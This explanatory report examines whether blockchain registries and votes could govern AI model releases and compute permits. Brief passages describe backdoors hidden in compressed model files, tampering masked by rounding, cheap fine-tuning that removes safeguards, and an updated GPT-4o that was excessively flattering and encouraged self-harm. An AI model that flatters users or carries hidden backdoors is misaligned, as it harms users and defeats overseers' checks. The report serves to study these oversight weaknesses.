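# On-chain governance of AI compute and model-weight registries: which blockchain voting and upgrade failures would carry over to AI release decisions

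## What is a ledger-based registry of AI models and compute?

A ledger-based registry of AI models and compute is a list of AI models, and of the chips that train and run them, that several parties keep in identical copies under agreed rules for adding entries. Governments commonly use registries. The US Food and Drug Administration registers food facilities and medical devices, and the European Union requires companies to register any chemical they manufacture or import above one tonne a year. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Model Registries* that governments should keep a similar list of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones, because governments now rely on whatever information developers volunteer. Their registry is a central database run by a government. In a ledger-based registry, a group keeps the list instead, so that no one member can quietly alter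 an entry. The registry may also give the group a way to decide, for instance, whether a company may release a model or keep using a block of chips.

People use public blockchains to make group decisions, mostly about money and software. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, token holders have governed multi-billion-dollar services this way for over a decade. Problems have included bought votes, stolen keys and communities that split in two. Whether an AI registry would have the same problems depends on how it works, especially on what happens between a vote and the event it concerns.

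### The parts of a ledger system

The usual kind of *ledger* is a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how one works. Users sign entries, computers gather the entries into blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the links that follow. When Alice pays Bob one bitcoin, every computer with a full copy of the Bitcoin ledger adds the same line. Bitcoin is a *public chain*, which anyone may read, use and help maintain. In a *permissioned consortium*, only identified organisations maintain the ledger, and they decide who joins. If some participants refuse a new rule that is incompatible with the old ones, the ledger splits in two, which is called a *hard fork*.

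A *signing key* is a secret number that its holder uses to make digital signatures, which anyone can check against a matching public number. For example, a developer might sign a model file so that customers can confirm where it came from. The check establishes only that the signer had the key, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes.

A *smart contract* is a program on the ledger that many computers run, all with the same result. For example, one could hold a buyer's deposit and pay the seller once the buyer signs for delivery. Because the results must agree, the program can use only data that somebody has already supplied to it, so it cannot check what is inside a warehouse or a data centre. Yaga and colleagues discuss this as the "oracle problem", in which a ledger preserves a false report just as it would a true one. Some contracts also have an *upgrade key*, a signing key whose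 holder can change the program.

A *token* is a transferable unit that a contract tracks, such as a share-like unit in a lending service that holders can sell on an exchange. Under *token-weighted voting*, each token counts as one vote. A *DAO*, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose members make decisions through programs on a ledger. For example, holders of the UNI token vote on changes to Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. A *multisig* is an account that acts only when *k* of its *n* key holders sign. A charity's account, for instance, might require three of its five trustees to approve each payment.

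### From proposal to execution

OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance* documents a standard voting contract that projects can copy and adjust. With its sample settings, a decision passes through these stages:

1. A member submits a proposal. It consists of a list of actions, each with a target program, an encoded instruction and a sum of money, plus a description in plain language. Only the actions run, so a voter who reads just the description is taking the proposer's word for the rest. A one-day voting delay follows.
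2. Holders vote for one week, either themselves or through delegates. The contract uses the balances that accounts held when voting opened. Nobody can vote, pass the tokens to a friend and vote with them again.
3. The contract counts. Let *F*, *N* and *A* be the votes for, against and abstaining, *S* the total supply of tokens and *q* the *quorum*, the minimum turnout as a share of supply. The proposal passes if *F* + *A* ≥ *qS* and *F* > *N*. The sample quorum is 4%, which the guide describes as the usual choice.
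4. A *timelock* holds the approved proposal for a set period. Its purpose is to let users who dislike the decision take their money out first. During this time a *vetoer*, if the DAO has one, can cancel the proposal.
5. The contract executes the actions. It can let anyone trigger this step, because the program has already checked the result.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, a public chain built for smart contracts. Half of them voted on the ledger, roughly as above. The other half voted on Snapshot, a service outside the ledger that costs voters nothing, and relied on a trusted party, nearly always a multisig, to carry out the result. The multisig's signers can decline to act, so the vote does not bind them. An AI registry that relies on companies and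 data centres to carry out its decisions looks more like this second group.

### What an entry would hold

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. A *weight hash* is a short fingerprint computed from the files that hold them. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character fingerprint whatever the size of the files, and changing a single bit of the input produces a completely different one. Yaga and colleagues estimate that finding any two inputs with the same fingerprint would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or some 36 trillion years at the speed of the whole Bitcoin network in 2015.

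Large models come as many files, so the fingerprint usually covers a list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that contains the hash of every file in the bundle and one signature over the whole list. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. A compressed copy of a model has different bits and therefore a different hash. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, gives such copies their own signed record. A matching hash identifies a file but does not show whether the model is safe.

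The rest of a model's entry could follow McKernon and colleagues' list: the developer, number of parameters, training compute and data, general architecture and hardware, security measures, test results, the model's functions, how the developer monitors it after deployment, and whether its weights are public. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, and Yaga and colleagues note that anyone can read a permissionless ledger, so a sensible design would put hashes on the ledger and keep the documents elsewhere. *Blockchain-based Trustworthy Federated Learning Architecture* (2021) describes an early example, in which a contract stores hashes of model parameters, the matching data version and the uploader's address, while the models stay off the ledger.

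A chip's entry could be shorter. It would need the chip's serial number, type, owner and site, and the expiry date of any permit to use it. Ideally, it would also include a public key whose matching private key is stored inside the chip, so that the chip can prove its identity. Somebody would still have to report when the chip moves or changes owner.

### Recording, authorising and enforcing

People who propose putting AI "on the blockchain" can mean any of three jobs, and it matters a good deal which.

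Recording a fact means adding an entry that others can later check, which requires no tokens or vote. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log that records model signatures but grants no permissions. A company can use the log to notice if a rogue insider has signed a model in its name.

Authorising an act means adding an entry that permits it. A *release authorisation*, for example, permits a given model to be deployed, published or changed. The group needs a rule for deciding when to add such entries, which exposes it to the voting and key-holding problems of public chains.

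An *enforcement point* is the person, institution or device that enforces the authorisation recorded in the entry. It could be a release manager who will not upload weights without an authorisation, a regulator who fines anyone who does, or a chip that will not run without a signature.

In a cryptocurrency the three jobs are one and the same, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. The entry that moves a token both records the transfer and is the transfer. Allen and colleagues write that the link between vote and execution "is broken" for AI models that run off the ledger. They suggest that developers could post deposits and forfeit them if they fail to prove that they trained a model as the group decided, but judge that current methods of proof fall far short of what state-of-the-art models would require.

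Recording and enforcement can also exist without authorisation, as in the scheme McKernon and colleagues propose. Developers must register a model before deploying it but need no licence, so there is no release vote for anyone to capture. A government fines those who do not comply, and businesses that use frontier models must verify that the models are registered.

If a registry has a release vote, someone who captures that vote controls only the authorisation. The effect of that authorisation depends on the enforcement point, and whoever controls that point can ignore the ledger.

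### Which decision is at stake?

"Releasing a model" covers several acts that differ in who carries them out and how easily anyone can reverse them. Compute permits add another act to these.

| Decision | Who or what must act on the entry | If the group wrongly says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model | The developer's own staff | The developer can stop, but outsiders may never learn of the use |
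| Access through a service | The developer or its cloud provider | The provider can cut off access; harm already done remains |
| Publication of weights | The developer, before the upload | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Change to a deployed model | Whoever runs the model | The operator can restore the old version, if it runs as a service |
| Permission to use compute | The data-centre operator or the chip | The permission ends when the permit expires |

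Publication differs from the other authorised actions because it is hard to reverse. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, explains that anyone can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and can cheaply retrain them on new data to remove safeguards. A later vote to revoke the authorisation would therefore change the registry entry but have very little other effect.

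The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose requires an entry before public deployment, so it would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. An authorisation tied only to a hash of a model's weights would not cover some changes to deployed models. Retraining alters the weights and hence the hash, but an operator can also change a service's behaviour without changing the hash, by giving the model new standing instructions or loosening a filter around it.

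### An example registry

Imagine a registry that covers every model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. It stores the models' weight hashes and issues release authorisations, each naming one weight hash and one kind of act, such as publishing the weights or offering access through a service. It also issues weekly compute permits, which are signed entries that allow listed chips to run for seven more days. Suppose for now that the chips check for a valid permit and stop without one.

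Three kinds of operator could run this registry. The numbers here are invented, apart from the settings borrowed from OpenZeppelin.

- A token vote. There are 100 million tokens, and anyone may buy them. The voting delay is one day, the vote lasts seven, the quorum is 4%, and a two-day timelock follows. Holders of 4 million tokens can pass a proposal on their own if nobody else turns up.
- A multisig. Nine known people hold keys, and any five signatures issue or revoke an entry. A decision can take an hour.
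- A permissioned consortium. Twelve organisations, among them AI developers, chip makers and public bodies, maintain the ledger, admit new members and cast one vote each.

Each version also needs some way to change the registry's own program, and therefore an upgrade key or an equivalent power that somebody holds.

The token version takes at least ten days to reach a decision, and a permit lasts only seven days. Holders could vote on permits well in advance, with several ballots open at once, but it would be simpler for them to approve a standing rule and let the contract issue permits automatically. An attacker would then target the rule. A release authorisation stands until somebody revokes it, whereas a compute permit lapses unless a person or program renews it. If the whole registry stopped working, every authorised model would therefore remain authorised, while every chip that enforced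 the permits would be idle within a week.

### When does a failure carry over?

That a DAO lost its treasury is not in itself evidence about AI. The failure had causes, and the example registry may or may not share them. Three questions settle most of it:

1. What condition makes the failure possible?
2. Does the example registry meet that condition, and under which kind of operator?
3. What would an attacker gain?

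In late voting, which Pahari and colleagues call vote sniping, a large holder waits until the last minutes of a ballot and then casts enough votes to reverse the result before anyone can respond. This requires a fixed deadline and enough uncast votes in one person's hands. The token version of the registry has such a deadline, but the multisig does not if it acts as soon as the fifth signature arrives. The token version could also remove much of the problem by extending voting when a proposal reaches its quorum late. Three of the DAOs in the study, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend it by two days.

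AI differs most from finance on the third question. Roughly, an attack with cost *C* and chance of success *p* is worthwhile only if *pV* > *C*, where *V* is the value of the prize. In a DAO, the prize is often a treasury that the attacker can take and sell. The example registry need not hold any money, so an ordinary thief would have little reason to attack it. But a developer whose finished model faces sceptical voters might value an authorisation very highly if some enforcement point would otherwise block the release. A rival might pay to have the authorisation refused.

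## Who has proposed or built one?

No organisation is known to run a registry like the example, but people have proposed most of its parts separately. The proposals with the strongest enforcement barely use a ledger. One AI network, Bittensor, already runs on a ledger with its own token, but that ledger governs payments and ownership and gives nobody the power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

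### Weekly signatures for AI chips

The example's weekly compute permits resemble an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered what regulation he would support if AI were very dangerous and superintelligence might be five years away. His first choice was legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

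It would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers add a trusted chip to new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, issue signatures that allow the hardware to keep running.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If one is missing, the hardware stops.

The signatures do not name a device, so the same three work everywhere. Buterin wants this because the bodies then have no practical way to keep one operator running while they stop the rest. They could still send the signatures privately to a favoured data centre and tell everyone else that they had not signed. To prevent this, the chip could optionally also require a zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic proof that it can check by itself, that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. The other data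 centres could then copy the signatures and run too. The design uses the blockchain only to publish signatures, with no tokens, ballots or list of models.

Buterin prefers a hardware control to a legal order because governments tend to exempt their militaries from safety laws, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He also expects a hardware limit to stay effective longer than most AI rules. For example, SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He concedes that the scheme has gaps and could only buy time, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

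Another difficulty is the chips that already exist. To cut compute by 90%, the bodies would need nine-tenths of it to be in hardware with the lock. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, every new chip had the lock and nobody retired an old one, the old chips would make up 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> of the total after *n* years. Their share would fall below a tenth after a little over three years, so the scheme would have to start well before the emergency.

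The three bodies also could not block one model's release without stopping nearly all other large-scale AI work. Buterin sketches the proposal in a few paragraphs, as something he would support if he were convinced that stronger measures were needed.

### Chips that check rules for themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes more capable hardware in much more detail. The device, called a flexHEG, holds an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside one tamper-proof enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore check how people use the chip and, if configured to, block that use. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the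 device uses to sign claims about itself. That system could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The device could verify claims and enforce rules. For example, a developer could use it to prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. The device could refuse to continue a large training run without a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that weights could leave a device only in encrypted form, and that only approved devices could decrypt them. Of the designs here, this comes closest to a release authorisation that enforces itself, since a copy on any other machine would be useless.

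Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states whose signatures the device would check before accepting a new rule. They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main protection is to require several major states to approve each rule, so that no single state could easily use the system for its own ends.

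FlexHEG needs signatures but not a ledger. A device that stores the states' public keys can check a signed rule by itself, much as a phone checks a software update, without knowing what any other device has received. The proposal includes a list of powerful AI chips, but Petrie and colleagues expect an international oversight body to keep it in a database. States might still want a ledger as a shared record of which rules they had signed and when, which would help them settle disputes.

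Nor could the hardware hold an unwilling state forever, because a state that makes its own chips could start making them without the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to ask when states would stay. It suggests that an agreement would be stable under roughly these conditions:

- The others would detect a defector quickly enough to keep its chance of winning the AI race at or below 75%.
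- States put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more.
- They do not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

A rough hand calculation gives nearly the same break-even point. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Defection is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. For a government that put the risk of catastrophe at only 2%, defection would be worth 1.10, which would give it a reason to leave. So the agreement depends a good deal on what governments believe about AI, and chip technology can't determine those beliefs.

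Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect high physical security and good verification methods to take several years. They recommend starting with existing technology, such as the confidential-computing features on some AI chips, along with seals and cameras. Even a finished device could not detect what people do with its output. For example, it could not determine whether a user searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them.

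### A government list

McKernon and colleagues propose a central registry that would need no new chips or ledger. National governments would run it directly, outsourcing as little as possible, and keep it "pragmatically confidential". Developers who failed to register would be fined a share of their annual turnover. The proposal sets the threshold for inclusion just above the models in use when it appeared in 2024, so that the registry would cover the next generation.

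McKernon and colleagues' aims are also modest. They want governments to know which models exist and what they can do, to identify those a given regulation covers, and to build some expertise of their own. Officials can do all this with an ordinary database, and within one country it is hard to see what a ledger would add, because the same government keeps the list and imposes the fines. The case for a ledger is somewhat stronger between countries. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to follow compatible standards, and two governments that distrust each other's records might prefer a shared ledger to either one's database.

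### Votes on how to train a model

Others have tried to give the public a say in how developers build AI. In their survey of cryptocurrency and AI, Allen and colleagues reviewed these efforts and considered whether DAOs could take them further. They concentrate on training, since it fixes most of a model's abilities and behaviour, and sort the decisions by how well they suit a community vote. They think voters could usefully discuss the smaller datasets used late in training, but not the enormous ones used first or the number of layers in a network, which is a matter for engineers. The decision on their list closest to a release vote is which test results a model must achieve before release. They think community input might be valuable there, but that the technical content would limit how much control a community could have.

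The experiments so far have been small. Anthropic took part in the Collective Constitutional AI project, in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model's behaviour. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. OpenAI funded similar work, including Inclusive.AI, which used DAO-style voting with underserved groups and examined how token distribution affected the results and people's sense of fairness. Organisers struggled with shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and polarising questions. Allen and colleagues add that such voting methods do not require a blockchain.

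They conclude that community governance of AI alignment has been "explored but not put into practice". They suspect the main obstacle is commercial, because AI companies have little reason to give up control unless regulators or competitors push them. Modulus Labs and Giza, which build networks for verifying AI computations, are looking at DAOs, but only to govern the networks' settings, not the models. No frontier developer is known to put its releases to a token vote.

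### Who controls Bittensor?

Bittensor is a marketplace for AI work, such as training models, that pays participants in a token called TAO. It is divided into *subnets*, separate contests in which an owner sets the task, miners do it and validators score the results. Covenant AI used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B in what the company describes as the largest decentralised training run of its kind.

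A multisig called the Triumvirate controls changes to Bittensor's code, and token holders do not vote on them. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the changes go through "sudo", the network's administrator access, which the Triumvirate holds. Its three keys all belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, and a Bittensor roadmap adds that two keys are enough. The foundation appointed the keyholders, who have had their keys since the network's early days, and the roadmap calls the arrangement centralised.

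According to earlier Bittensor documentation, a single key controlled everything until the network gave the Triumvirate the power to propose changes and a Senate the power to approve them. An attacker would then have needed both a Triumvirate member and a majority of Senate seats. The developers have since removed the Senate vote from the software, so the keyholders now face fewer formal checks.

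This conflicts with Allen and colleagues, who give Bittensor as an example of token-weighted voting. The network's own documentation is better evidence on who can change the code, though the confusion is understandable because tokens do count for other things. Large stakes win the limited places on the root network, which pays dividends from the subnets. Since July 2026, people have also been able to gain ownership of a subnet by locking up tokens long enough to accumulate "conviction". Bittensor's upgrade list, *Releases*, gives the threshold as 18% from August. Yet the keyholders can change the rules under which token holders compete for subnets. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* explained before the launch that takeovers could begin only once a sudo transaction had switched them on.

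The developers do plan to replace sudo. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, a change to the code would go through these steps:

1. One of at most 20 approved proposers submits the change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote. Two votes in favour send the change on; two against, or a failure to decide in time, end it.
3. Up to 32 reviewers vote during a delay that starts at 24 hours and can grow to two days as objections come in. Sixteen seats go to leading subnet owners and 16 to large stakeholders, and both groups rotate every 60 days.
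4. The change takes effect at once if 75% of reviewers support it, and fails if 51% oppose it. Otherwise it takes effect when the delay ends.

If every seat were filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within a day or two to stop a change. Reviewers could not propose changes, and Triumvirate members could be replaced only through the same process, so the members would have to approve their own replacements. According to the plan, the review stage adds no check until people fill the seats. TAO Daily reported that the system would arrive in summer 2026, but it was not operating in early August and is not among the upgrades listed through October, so sudo probably still governs the network.

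The foundation has also shown that it can halt the chain. On 2 July 2024 a thief began draining users' wallets with keys stolen through a malicious software package. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the foundation noticed after 20 minutes and, 15 minutes later, put the validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. No vote took place, and there was hardly time for one. The halt also prevented honest users from moving their money, and it was still in place about 35 hours later. According to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*, the foundation has since said that it wants to spread the chain's computers across several organisations, partly to make the chain harder to shut down.

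In April 2026 a dispute broke out over who really holds this power. Covenant AI left the network, and its founder, Sam Dare, published a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He wrote that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he likes. He also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending its subnets' token rewards, taking away its moderation powers, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens at damaging moments. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

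Steeves replied the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, referring to the token rewards. He said he had sold some of his Covenant tokens, as any holder could, and that this had affected the rewards in the usual way. He admitted that he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents confirm that three appointed keyholders run the upgrades. Outsiders cannot tell from the ledger whether Steeves in effect directs all three, as Dare claims, because a valid signature does not show who told the signer to sign.

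Covenant said it would keep training models elsewhere. It lost its place in Bittensor's reward system by leaving, but the dispute was not about permission to release Covenant-72B, because Bittensor does not grant such permission.

### Who decides on releases in late 2026?

The company that made a model usually decides whether to release it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), in the weeks before it released Fable 5, the company tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations.

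A government can intervene after a model is released. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company had suspended access by the next day. Its other models stayed available.

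The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic obeyed the order, although *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called it disproportionate.

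The government relied on export control powers it already had, and Anthropic enforced the order without any registry, ballot or special chip. Bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress. The token version of the example registry would have needed at least ten days to reach the same decision, though the multisig could have matched the government's speed. Neither would have given the public the reasons for the order unless its rules required the signers or proposers to publish them. The order worked as quickly as it did only because customers used both models through a service that Anthropic could switch off.

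## What can a ledger enforce once model weights exist as files?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A vote on a ledger could not have done this, because it changes only the ledger.

### Why a vote can move a token but not a file

When a DAO's members vote to pay Alice 50 tokens, the contract pays her by changing her balance and the treasury's. A treasurer who dislikes the result cannot withhold the payment.

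Suppose the members of the example registry vote against releasing a model. The contract records "refused" next to the model's weight hash, but the weights remain on the developer's disks, and an employee can upload them as easily as before. The contract also can't carry out a vote for release, because it has no copy of the weights to publish. The developer could put the weights on a public chain before the vote, but anyone could then download them, so the model would already be released.

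Encryption would help a little. A developer could publish encrypted weights and split the decryption key among nine people, so that any five could open the file after a vote. That would make a promised release hard to withdraw, if someone had checked that the encrypted file contained the model. The developer could still release the model early, because it would still have the original weights.

The forfeitable deposit that Allen and colleagues suggest tries to make disobedience expensive instead of impossible.

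### When would a deposit deter a developer?

A contract can hold a developer's deposit and take it away, since the deposit consists of tokens. The hard part is connecting the forfeiture to what the developer did.

Let *V* be what a developer would gain by releasing a model against the group's decision, and *D* the deposit. Let *p* be the chance of losing the deposit after an unauthorised release, and *e* the chance of losing it by mistake after obeying. A developer that cares only about money will obey if

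(*p* − *e*)*D* > *V*.

Suppose *V* is $90 million and *e* is 5%. If the developer would publish the weights under its own name, people would notice, so *p* might be 95%, and any deposit above $100 million would be enough. If it would instead use the model secretly inside the company, *p* might be only 10%, and the deposit would have to exceed $1.8 billion. At a cost of capital of 8%, tying up those sums would cost $8 million and $144 million a year.

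*V* is probably the hardest of these to estimate. The group has to set the deposit before release, and perhaps before training, when nobody knows how good the model will be. If early sales turn out to be worth $1 billion, a $100 million deposit won't deter the developer from releasing it. A company that expects the release to decide who leads the industry might forfeit almost any deposit, and so might a government that wants the model for its military. Once the developer has lost the deposit, it also has no further reason to hold back.

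The forfeiture rule can create new problems. If the contract takes the deposit whenever a registered file appears in public, a rival could steal the weights and publish them to hurt the developer. If theft is an excuse, someone has to judge whether the weights were stolen. And if whoever reports a breach receives the whole deposit, the developer can ask an ally to report it and hand the money back.

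Allen and colleagues' version also needs proof of how the developer trained the model. In one approach they describe, anyone can dispute a posted result for a limited time, after which the contract penalises whoever was wrong. This suits calculations that a challenger can repeat, but repeating a frontier training run would require the data and a huge number of chips, and would probably still produce different weights because most training involves randomness.

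Cryptographic proofs would spare the challenger this work, but they are slow to generate. In one benchmark that the survey cites, it took around a minute on a powerful cloud machine to prove that a network of about 18 million parameters had produced a given output. Trusted hardware adds far less overhead, under 7% when running a model, but its users must trust the manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine.

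*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes that developers keep an append-only chain of records during training, which outsiders could use to check whether a given piece of data was used. The check is most complete when the developer discloses both the data and the model, which frontier companies seldom do. Such records could support a penalty for breaking a rule about training data, but they would not help to detect an unauthorised release.

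Deposits therefore seem best suited to breaches that are public and only moderately profitable. Even then, someone must require the developer to post the deposit. A government could do that by law, or a cloud provider could make it a condition of renting out chips.

### What does a matching hash prove?

A matching hash identifies a file, but a different hash doesn't show that the model behaves differently, since a tiny change to one weight gives a new hash without changing the behaviour. A list of permitted hashes is therefore much more useful than a list of forbidden ones. A data centre that runs only permitted files will refuse an altered copy of a forbidden model, whereas one that blocks only forbidden files will run it.

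But a list of permitted hashes could grow very long. People constantly compress open models and *fine-tune* them (train them a little further on new data). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. If even one in a thousand needed authorisation, the token version of the example registry would have to hold 2,000 ballots.

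A compressed copy could inherit the original's authorisation if outsiders could confirm that it is a faithful copy. Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether they can in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, which examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of these, 198 contained weight files, and none included enough information for a stranger to repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file, bit for bit. All 198 lacked details of the software environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and GGUF has no field for them.

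A registry could probably make compressed model files reproducible by requiring publishers to record all the settings used to create them. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, and exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files on standard PC processors. Until publishers record these settings, a signature on a compressed copy shows who released it but doesn't rule out that the signer hid a backdoor in it. Accepting copies that differ slightly from the reproduced file is also risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless rounding differences could mask random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped the statistical check.

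Fine-tuned copies are harder to check, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that uses patterns left in the weights by training to score how likely it is that one model came from another. An investigator could use this test to trace a suspicious model to its source. But descent would be a poor reason to extend the original model's authorisation to a copy, since the copy may have been fine-tuned to remove its safeguards.

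Conversely, an operator can make a service more dangerous without changing the hash, for instance by letting the model run code and send email. Maruseac and colleagues' signing format can cover some of what surrounds the weights, including configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. A registry could also require hashes of the standing instructions, the filters and the list of tools. Each small edit would then need a new entry, and somebody would still have to check that the live service matched the entry.

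Customers of a hosted model can't see the weight file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the intermediate steps of a calculation, and a verifier randomly checks them against the registered weights. The protocol catches a provider that submits the real steps of a substitute model. A more capable cheater could try to forge the steps, and the paper tests several such attacks. Even a perfect check would show only which weights produced an answer, not what filters were around them.

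### What if the entry is false?

*Blockchain as a Platform for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency* (Akther, Arobee and colleagues, 2025) suggests storing hashes of model versions on a blockchain with their performance metrics, and argues that this would help keep AI systems accountable. But somebody has to supply the metrics. Suppose a developer submits a report saying its model could not help testers design a dangerous virus. The ledger can show which key signed the report and when, and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the testers tried hard or tested that model at all.

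This is the oracle problem again. An *oracle* is a service that brings outside data to a ledger. According to Allen and colleagues, it can guarantee that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right. A common design uses a committee whose members fetch the data separately and combine their answers, which works if few enough members are dishonest, for instance under a third. This is a sensible way to get a share price, but if nine members fetch the same safety report from a developer's website, their agreement confirms the report's contents, not its accuracy.

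To find out more, the nine would need access to the model and the skill to test it. They would then be acting as evaluators, and the ledger would only record their results. Their tests could still miss a backdoor planted in training. Allen and colleagues note that no generally effective method exists for detecting one, even with access to the weights.

A permanent record of a false report has some value because the developer can't quietly replace it and a court could use it as evidence. This should discourage lying to the extent that developers expect somebody to discover the truth.

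A ledger may not show who initiated an entry. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (Moore, 2026) discusses AnchorRegistry, a registry of digital works that Moore founded. The operator submits every entry so that users don't have to hold cryptocurrency. Every entry therefore carries the operator's address, and a reader can't tell whether a user requested it or the operator made it up.

In Moore's solution, the user's browser generates a secret, *K*, and sends the operator only a hash of *K* combined with the entry's identifier. The operator includes this hash in the entry. If the user later reveals *K*, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the holder of *K* initiated the entry.

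Moore also argues that a user who cannot produce *K* has no case against the operator, but this seems wrong. The contract checks only that the hash is not zero, so a dishonest operator could invent a secret and file an entry in a user's name. A user who rightly accused the operator of this would be unable to produce the secret, because the operator invented it. It might help the user to show that the secret they used for earlier entries does not fit this one, but a user could also have switched secrets on purpose.

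An AI registry could more easily prevent its secretariat from forging entries. Frontier developers are few and well known, and they can manage signing keys, so each could sign its own entries before the secretariat submitted them. Signatures would not stop the secretariat from hiding entries, though. AnchorRegistry's operator can suppress entries in the index that people search, even though they stay on the chain. A registry secretariat with the same power could make a revocation hard to find.

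### Why can't anyone recall published weights?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people used through its service. Outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights, which were being downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month when the paper was written.

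Removing the official copy makes a model harder to find, but any one person who still has the file can spread it again. If 1,000 people have the file and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them do is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

Anyone with a copy can also easily switch off filters that run alongside the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. That model was closed, and they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which OpenAI could at least restrict afterwards.

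Since a group can't undo a mistaken approval, it has good reason to authorise release in stages, as Casper and colleagues discuss, with limited access through a service before the weights are published. A registry could require a separate authorisation for each stage, but it would have no such control over weights that a thief published.

### Who could refuse to act?

The main candidates for enforcing a release authorisation can refuse different things.

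| Enforcement point | What it could refuse | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | To rent chips to, or host, an unauthorised model | Models on private hardware |
| Chip | To run without a valid signature | Older chips and chips made without the lock |
| Court | To let a company keep offering the model | Anonymous users and companies beyond its reach |
| Customer | To buy an unregistered model | Anyone who does not need customers |

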